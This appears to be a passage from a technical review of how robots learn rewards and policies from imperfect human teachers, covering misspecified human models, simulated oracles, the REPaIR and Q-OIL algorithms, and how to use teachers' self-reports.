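Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small misspecification can cause a large error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that it can in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. This person is unusually drawn to the exact actions in the demonstrations, but otherwise behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. Real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in this way.

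Under stricter conditions, the error has a limit. If θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward and θ̃ for the robot's estimate, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D

D measures how much the person's real choices differ from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person visits. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The main condition, log-concavity, roughly requires that raising the reward for an option never makes a person who already prefers it switch to something else. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition.

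Halving D halves the upper bound on the squared error. The error itself can rise while the bound falls, so the theorem doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's example. The bound can also be very high. For instance, if a person misunderstands how a machine moves, Hong and colleagues' upper bound on D contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

The researchers tested the theory with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to compensate too little for gravity and crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gradually shifted the robot's human model from near-perfect play to this policy. The robot got better at inferring where the pad was as the model came closer to the players' behavior. This is encouraging, but the robot had only one number to infer, and the researchers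 knew which direction to adjust the model. A team that relies on teachers' own accounts may adjust it in the wrong direction.

Ignoring a systematic error can be worse for the robot than the error itself. In simulations, *Human irrationality* found that the kind of irrationality made some difference when the robot knew which kind it was dealing with, but always assuming a Boltzmann model did far more harm. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes she has seen both concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

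A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two products and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she compared them fairly will learn that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes she had, and the robot becomes more confident in the opposite of what she wants.

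Self-reports like those of the chess players, who overstated how widely they had searched, may do the most harm in this case. If a welder says she considered other paths for a robot's arm, and the robot's model includes those paths among her options, the robot will infer that she had a reason to reject them. It may then avoid a better path that she never thought of. No experiment described here has tested this with a real teacher, but it follows from how these algorithms interpret choices.

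### Imitating a driver who wants something else

A flawless recording of someone's driving can still teach a car the wrong behaviour. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 metres per second keeps a gap of 1.2 seconds, or 36 metres, but would want two seconds, or 60 metres, when she is a passenger. A car that imitates her perfectly will keep 36 metres. More recordings would only reinforce that gap, so the error is systematic even though every label correctly describes how she drives.

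A driver's own instructions may not help. Basu and colleagues found that most people preferred the driving style they believed was their own, which was often not how they drove. Such a driver could sincerely ask for a car that drives as she does, and an engineer who followed her request exactly would give her a different style from the one she wants.

Basu and colleagues measured the difference between people's actual and preferred driving styles, and people's difficulty in recognising their own driving. They replayed recordings and did not train a car to imitate anyone, so the effect on a learned policy is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for plain imitation, which learns about style only from the recordings.

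The effect on safety is less certain. Participants generally preferred a more defensive style than their own, so a car that copied them would usually leave smaller margins than they wanted. But when a slow car forced a lane change, several drove more defensively than the experiment's defensive car and still preferred that car's style, so copying them there would produce more caution than they wanted. An automated car might also brake sooner than a person, which would make the same margin less dangerous. The experiment did not measure crashes, so it can't show whether a car that copied people would crash more often.

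## What can replace the assumption of an ideal teacher?

Researchers have tried making simulated teachers more like people, writing algorithms that depend less on each signal, having the robot work out how a particular person teaches, and helping people teach better. All four approaches have improved learning in some experiments. The algorithms that best tolerate bad teaching check it against a reliable measure of success. They help least when the teacher is the robot's only source of information about what to do.

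### Simulated teachers that behave more like people

The easiest change is to make the oracle wrong some of the time. *PREDILECT* (2024), a paper on learning from people's preferences and the reasons behind them, used an oracle with a 10% error rate. Such errors are random, so a method that handles them could still fail with a teacher who makes the same mistake every time.

People also make more errors when the options are close. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026) is about dividing images into labelled regions rather than about robots, but it is unusual in checking its oracle against people. The oracle chose whichever of two candidate outlines was closer to the correct answer. Twenty people made 600 such judgements and agreed with the oracle 92% of the time. Agreement was 97% when one outline was clearly better and 84% when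 the two were nearly equal. An oracle that erred 8% of the time everywhere would match the overall rate but make more than twice as many mistakes as people on the easy comparisons and half as many on the hard ones. The researchers therefore also tested their method with errors only in the near-ties.

A team can go further by using the five-attribute feedback model from Huang and colleagues to set an oracle's delay, strictness and other attributes from recordings of real teachers. In Huang and colleagues' own recordings, every participant took some time to respond, and 90% slightly favoured praise.

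For interventions, Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated teacher from their recordings of eight people, who tended to take over when the robot stopped making progress. At each step, the program looks at how much the value V*, which estimates how close the robot is to success, has changed over the last k steps:

P(take over at step t) = α if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

The two probabilities account for people not always reacting to the same thing. The researchers tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted when people took over, a window of k = 9 and a threshold of δ = −0.158, with α at about 0.6. After taking over, the program steers with a half-trained policy and keeps control for a length of time drawn from the recorded interventions, excluding the longest quarter.

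Because the threshold is negative, a robot that stands still, and so has a change of zero, doesn't trigger the higher probability. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a robot 20 steps from success has a value of about 0.82. To trigger the rule, its value would have to fall below 0.66, roughly the value of a robot 41 steps from success, within nine steps. That looks more like dropping an object than pausing. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe their rule as a response to stagnation, but the version they fitted responds mostly to apparent setbacks, some of which may be errors in the learned value function.

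### What a perfect ranking proves

Developers use simulated teachers mainly to choose between algorithms, so the most useful test of a simulated teacher is whether it produces the same ranking of algorithms as real people do. In one study, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 training runs. The methods ranked in the same order by final success rate with one simulated teacher as with the people (a rank correlation of 1.0). Two other simulated teachers produced different orders. One took over at random, and the other, which reacted to single bad actions, favoured HG-DAgger.

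Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But swapping two adjacent methods would lower the correlation only to 0.94, and with eight human runs per method, some could easily swap places if other people took part. Two of the methods failed to learn in the time available. Three others were the researchers' own algorithm and two versions of it, one without imitation and one without its bonus. The result is good evidence that the simulated teacher can tell good methods from bad ones on these tasks, but weak evidence that it can tell which of two good ones is better.

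Tuning the rule on human data is less of a problem because the researchers tuned it to predict takeovers, not to rank algorithms. However, both tasks in the test were among the three that supplied the tuning data, so the test doesn't show that the same settings would work for a new task. The rule's scores for predicting takeovers are also less certain, because the researchers call both the tuning data and the test data "held-out" and it is unclear whether the two overlapped.

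The simulated teacher also needs V*, which comes from a policy that has already learned the task. The teacher uses one set of parameters for everybody, so it can't represent someone who becomes stricter as the robot improves.

### Checking feedback against results

A robot can depend less on its teacher by asking for feedback less often. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) describes a simulated robot arm that requested feedback only when its learning stalled or got worse. This saves the teacher's time, but the feedback in the experiments came from an oracle, and a robot that gets fewer answers has fewer chances to average out a wrong one.

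Other methods give less weight to the teacher's answers. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) describes one that assumes people respond at random 10% of the time, and another that adjusts its confidence in a teacher according to how well new feedback agrees with old. Checking for agreement can catch occasional slips, but not a consistent error, such as approving the same bad move every time.

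Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, check the teacher against the reward instead. Their algorithm, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), requires a correct reward function, though a simple one will do, such as 100 points for grasping a cup and a small charge per step. It works as follows:

1. During a run, the robot records each state, its action there and the teacher's feedback.
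2. At the end of the run, it adds up the total reward.
3. For each recorded combination of state, action and feedback, it stores the highest total of any run that contained it.
4. It turns this number into a trust score between 0 and 1.
5. It keeps the feedback if trust is high, reverses it if trust is very low, and discards it otherwise.

For approval, the trust score is

trust = (best total for this combination − lowest stored total) / (highest stored total − lowest stored total)

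For disapproval, it is 1 minus that fraction. Suppose the stored totals range from −20 to 80, and the robot keeps feedback with a trust of at least 0.85 and reverses feedback with a trust of 0.05 or less, as in one of the experiments.

| Feedback | Best total of a run with this move | Trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 70 | 0.90 | Kept |
| Approval | 30 | 0.50 | Discarded |
| Disapproval | 80 | 0 | Reversed to approval |
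| Disapproval of a small detour | 78 | 0.02 | Reversed to approval |

In the last row, the algorithm wrongly overrules the teacher. She was right that the detour wasn't the best move, but it lost only two points and the run still ended well. If she had approved of the detour, her approval would have had a trust of 0.98 and the robot would have kept it. REPaIR can therefore catch feedback that contradicts the outcome of a run, but it does little about leniency, which did the most damage in the Taxi simulation.

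The researchers tested REPaIR on a simulated task of placing objects in two bins, with feedback that was wrong in a chosen share of states. These systematic errors make the test demanding. They added REPaIR to three existing algorithms, each with a setting for how much to trust the teacher, and compared the results with those of the original algorithms at ten values of that setting.

When only 40% of states received correct feedback, the versions with REPaIR did significantly better than 80% to 100% of the settings. When all the feedback was correct, they did significantly worse than half of the settings for one algorithm and 60% for another. REPaIR is therefore useful when a team doesn't know how good its teacher is. Even so, it beat learning without any feedback only when at least 60% of states (80% for one of the algorithms) received correct feedback.

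None of these experiments used a human teacher. In a test on a real robot arm, the feedback came from a camera system that could not detect a cup when the arm blocked its view. REPaIR did better on average, but with five runs per method the difference was not statistically significant (p = .44).

### Using interventions as hints

Teegavarapu and colleagues' algorithm, Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning), also needs a reward for success, but it doesn't try to decide whether a correction was right. It treats the correction as a hint about what is worth trying. The robot keeps two estimates of how good each action is, which researchers call critics, and moves them towards these targets after each step:

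Q_task(s, a) → r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) → r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task's own reward, and b is a bonus that applies only when the person was in control. The policy learns to pick actions with a high Q_opt and is also weakly trained to copy the person. Both targets use Q_task to estimate future reward, so the bonus doesn't spread back from the correction to the mistake that prompted it. In a small grid world, a learner with only one estimate spread the bonus to every square it had visited and got stuck. On simulated robot arms, the version with two estimates worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one failed when the bonus was large.

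The bonus is small enough that the robot eventually favors better actions over bad corrections. With b = 0.025 and γ = 0.99, each wasted step close to success reduces the discounted return by about 0.01, so the bonus can make up for a correction that wastes two steps, but not three. The bonus also has less influence as interventions become a smaller share of the robot's recorded experience. For that share to shrink, the person must step in less as the robot improves, but the unnecessary corrections in Wang and colleagues' shape-sorting experiment suggest that people may not.

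Q-OIL's main result is a success rate 10 to 50% higher than that of competing methods. On a real robot arm, the researchers measured this on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, undoing a shirt button and inserting a peg. They gave each method limited practice, then tested it in 10 to 20 attempts per task. Q-OIL also needed almost 30% less human effort. But only one person supervised the training, and with so few attempts, one extra success raises the rate by 5 to 10 percentage points.

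Two harder tasks used a pair of robot arms and a pretrained vision-language-action model. Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. Q-OIL poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the best competing method. The difference on the bottle task is much too large to be due to chance variation across test attempts, but the difference on the coffee task could be.

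Much of Q-OIL's benefit seems to come from tolerating bad corrections. When the simulated teacher's corrections were perfect, algorithms that imitate corrections directly did about as well as Q-OIL. Q-OIL's lead was largest when the corrections were weakest.

Like REPaIR, Q-OIL requires that the robot be able to detect when it has succeeded. A gripper can detect whether it is holding a cup, but a car has no comparable way to check whether its passenger likes how far it stays behind the vehicle in front.

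### Working out how a particular person teaches

When there is no reward to check against, a robot can try to learn the person's goal and their way of teaching together. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* does this with Bayes' rule:

new belief in (θ, φ) ∝ old belief in (θ, φ) × P(u | x, θ, φ)

θ is the goal, φ is the teaching strategy, and the last term is the probability that someone with that goal and strategy would do u in situation x.

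The paper's example is a robot that must sort screws into short and long. The teacher points to one short screw at a time. Some teachers choose the longest screw that still counts as short, because it reveals the most about the limit, while others choose any short screw. In a simplified version, the screws measure 1 to 10 cm, the limit is either 4 or 8 cm, and the robot initially considers all four combinations of limit and teacher type equally likely. The teacher points to the 4 cm screw and then to the 2 cm one.

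| Limit and strategy | Belief after the 4 cm screw | Belief after the 2 cm screw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm, points to the longest short screw | 73% | 0% |
| 4 cm, points to any short screw | 18% | 80% |
| 8 cm, points to the longest short screw | 0% | 0% |
| 8 cm, points to any short screw | 9% | 20% |

After the first screw, the robot is 91% sure that the limit is 4 cm. The second screw, which is 2 cm long, shows that this teacher doesn't always pick the longest. That makes her first choice less informative, and the robot's confidence drops to 80%. A robot that assumed all teachers always pick the longest would have been certain of the limit after the first screw and unable to explain the second.

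In simulations of the sorting task with 100,000 users, the robot that inferred the strategy made fewer mistakes than robots that assumed one. It did well over time even when it started with wrong estimates of how common each strategy was. In a separate simulation with demonstrations on a grid, the robot could not tell some strategies apart when the teachers were nearly optimal, because their demonstrations were too similar. The method also assumes that each person keeps to one strategy, though the paper suggests giving older evidence less weight in case a person's strategy changes.

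### Recovering real people's strategies

*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, by Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, shows that a robot could recover a real teacher's strategy from logged feedback. They asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which a player has to find three cards that match. Cards match if each of four features, such as colour, is either the same on all three or different on all three. Each board had only one correct answer, so a wrong choice could still be partly right, by including some of the correct cards or by satisfying the rule for some of the features.

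The researchers fitted a formula to each person's scores, and the formulas explained 84% of the variation on average. Twenty people gave partial credit for both correct cards and features, nine only for correct cards, and seven only for features. Some of the good fit probably comes from correct answers, which people nearly always scored close to full marks. Still, the formulas matched how people explained their scoring in interviews, which is another sign that people can report what mattered to them.

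Georgiou and colleagues then used each person's formula to label 10 million simplified boards and trained a separate network on each set. The networks' accuracy averaged 62.9% and ranged from 3.2% to 100%. The correct cards still get the highest score when a formula gives credit for either kind of partial success, so the poor results probably came from scores that were hard to learn from rather than a wrong goal. People who knew more about machine learning didn't have significantly better strategies. A team therefore can't assume that a consistent, sensible teacher is effective, or that hiring engineers as teachers would solve the problem.

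### A poor teacher or an unusual goal?

Suppose a person keeps guiding a robot's arm the long way round a table. She may be bad at steering, or she may want the arm to stay away from her laptop. If everything she does is equally probable under both explanations, more demonstrations will never show which one is right.

This problem is inherent in the Boltzmann model, because its predictions depend only on β multiplied by the value of each action. If one person cares half as much about the outcome as another but chooses more reliably, with twice the β, the model predicts the same behavior for both. In the extreme case, a person who always picks the worst route for one goal is indistinguishable from someone who always picks the best route for the opposite goal.

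The robot needs information from elsewhere. A team could have the person teach a task whose goal the team already knows, estimate her teaching habits from that, and use the estimate when she teaches something new. This would work only if her habits carried over between tasks, which none of these experiments tested. Milli and Dragan also showed that a more accurate model of a person's teaching does not guarantee a better guess about her goal.

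It can also help to ask people why they made a choice. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), people wrote traffic rules for a robot and then chose between paths. Some rejected a path because it broke both a major rule and a minor one, although they would have accepted breaking the minor one alone. The system recorded only the rejection. Following Basu and colleagues, the paper suggests also asking which feature was most responsible for the choice, a kind of question people tend to answer well.

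### Showing the teacher what the robot has learned

Teachers may choose poor examples because they can't see what the robot has already learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a learner reveal its guess before each demonstration. When the teacher picked up an object, the learner predicted where it would go by averaging over all the rules it had not ruled out, then indicated that place.

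In an online experiment, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught the learner twice, once without seeing its guesses and once while seeing them.

| Learner | Effect of showing its guesses |
|---|---|
| Wrongly expected the nearest bin for everything | It learned better, and people gave more examples from the outer ring |
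| Had no prior expectation | It learned no better, but people judged its understanding more accurately |
| Could not perceive shape | It performed worse, but people overestimated it less |

Guesses are most useful when the learner has a misunderstanding the teacher can fix. When the learner couldn't perceive shape, people kept giving examples until they realised it would never learn the rule. Everyone taught without the guesses first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, although participants had already done a practice task and passed a quiz on the rules.

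The researchers repeated the experiment with 17 students and a real robot that only looked towards the bin it expected. Nine students worked out what the gaze meant, and their robots learned better. The other eight thought the robot was watching them or nodding, and their robots showed no such improvement. The nine may have been more attentive teachers, but explaining the signal in advance has little downside. Hardly anyone noticed that the robot turned its head more slowly when it was less confident.

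A robot can convey its confidence more directly through touch. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey describes soft pads around a robot's arm that inflate under the teacher's hand where the robot is unsure. The robot trains several policies on the same demonstrations and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. This disagreement can reveal where the robot needs more examples, but not where the teacher has been consistently wrong, because the policies would all agree on the same mistake. Losey reports from a review of his group's work that such communication mostly helps, but isn't worth the effort when there is little to gain or when people struggle to understand the signal.

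### Training teachers and letting them revise

The best evidence for training teachers is the headset experiment by Sun and colleagues, which trained people's movements directly and didn't require them to know what was wrong with their demonstrations.

A team can also choose a type of advice that people give well. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people who told a learner what to do gave more accurate advice, gave more of it, and kept going for longer than people who judged what it had done. They also rated their own advice as more accurate, so in this study the self-ratings correctly showed which group was more accurate.

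Another option is to let people improve the robot's behaviour a little at a time, so that they never have to show it a perfect movement. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), five people each trained a robot by re-ranking its proposed movements or adjusting one of them, after which it proposed new ones. With about five pieces of feedback per task, the robot outperformed a system trained in advance with expert labels.

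Letting teachers replay and revise their old signals is a different approach, with less evidence behind it. Revision could remove slips, but probably not habits that the teacher doesn't know about. The choice blindness experiments also suggest that people may defend whatever a team presents as their own earlier answer. A safer design would hide the original answer, ask for a new one and compare the two.

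### Rules for using self-reports

Self-reports can still be useful if a team asks people about things they know and checks the rest. The rules below follow from the evidence, but researchers have tested few of them by measuring what a robot learns.

| Rule | Closest evidence | Tested on what a robot or agent learns? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what mattered, not how much or how often | Interviews agreed with the scoring formulas that Georgiou and colleagues recovered | No |
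| Ask about a recent event in broad categories | Experts told Zhu and colleagues how serious a situation was when they took over | Yes, on a simulated highway: the policy crashed or left the road less often with these answers |
| Take delay, accuracy and strictness from a log | Self-reports did not clearly match the log in Huang and colleagues' cup task | No |
| Check a written reward against choices between examples | Muslimani and colleagues showed some reward designers a score for this | Yes, in a small study: agents landed on the pad more often with the score |
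| Have people judge the robot's behaviour | Researchers often use such ratings to evaluate a finished system | Not against asking people in advance |

A team needs a log even when a teacher's self-report seems plausible, because it can't otherwise tell which kind of error it has. If the delay a teacher reports differs from the logged delay, the algorithm should use the logged figure. If she says she is strict but her logged decisions score as lenient, the formula for strictness may be wrong, so it makes sense to replay a few of those decisions and ask her about them before changing anything.

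People should judge the robot's behaviour because they often can't foresee what their instructions will lead to. The participants who wrote traffic rules found it somewhat difficult to picture how their combined rules would affect the robot, and the researchers suggested showing them its behaviour while they wrote. A driver who asks for a car that drives like her could try several driving styles before the team trains anything.

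Ratings of behaviour have their own biases. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), ten people taught a robot arm and repeatedly rated the best movement it could choose with what it had learned. The researchers suspected that people were more lenient after five rounds of teaching than after ten, which would make early and late ratings hard to compare. In a re-ranking experiment, five users scored the movements learned by other people's robots as well as their own. A team can borrow this precaution and mix unlabelled recordings from different teachers and stages of training, so that raters don't know which robot is theirs or how long it has been learning.
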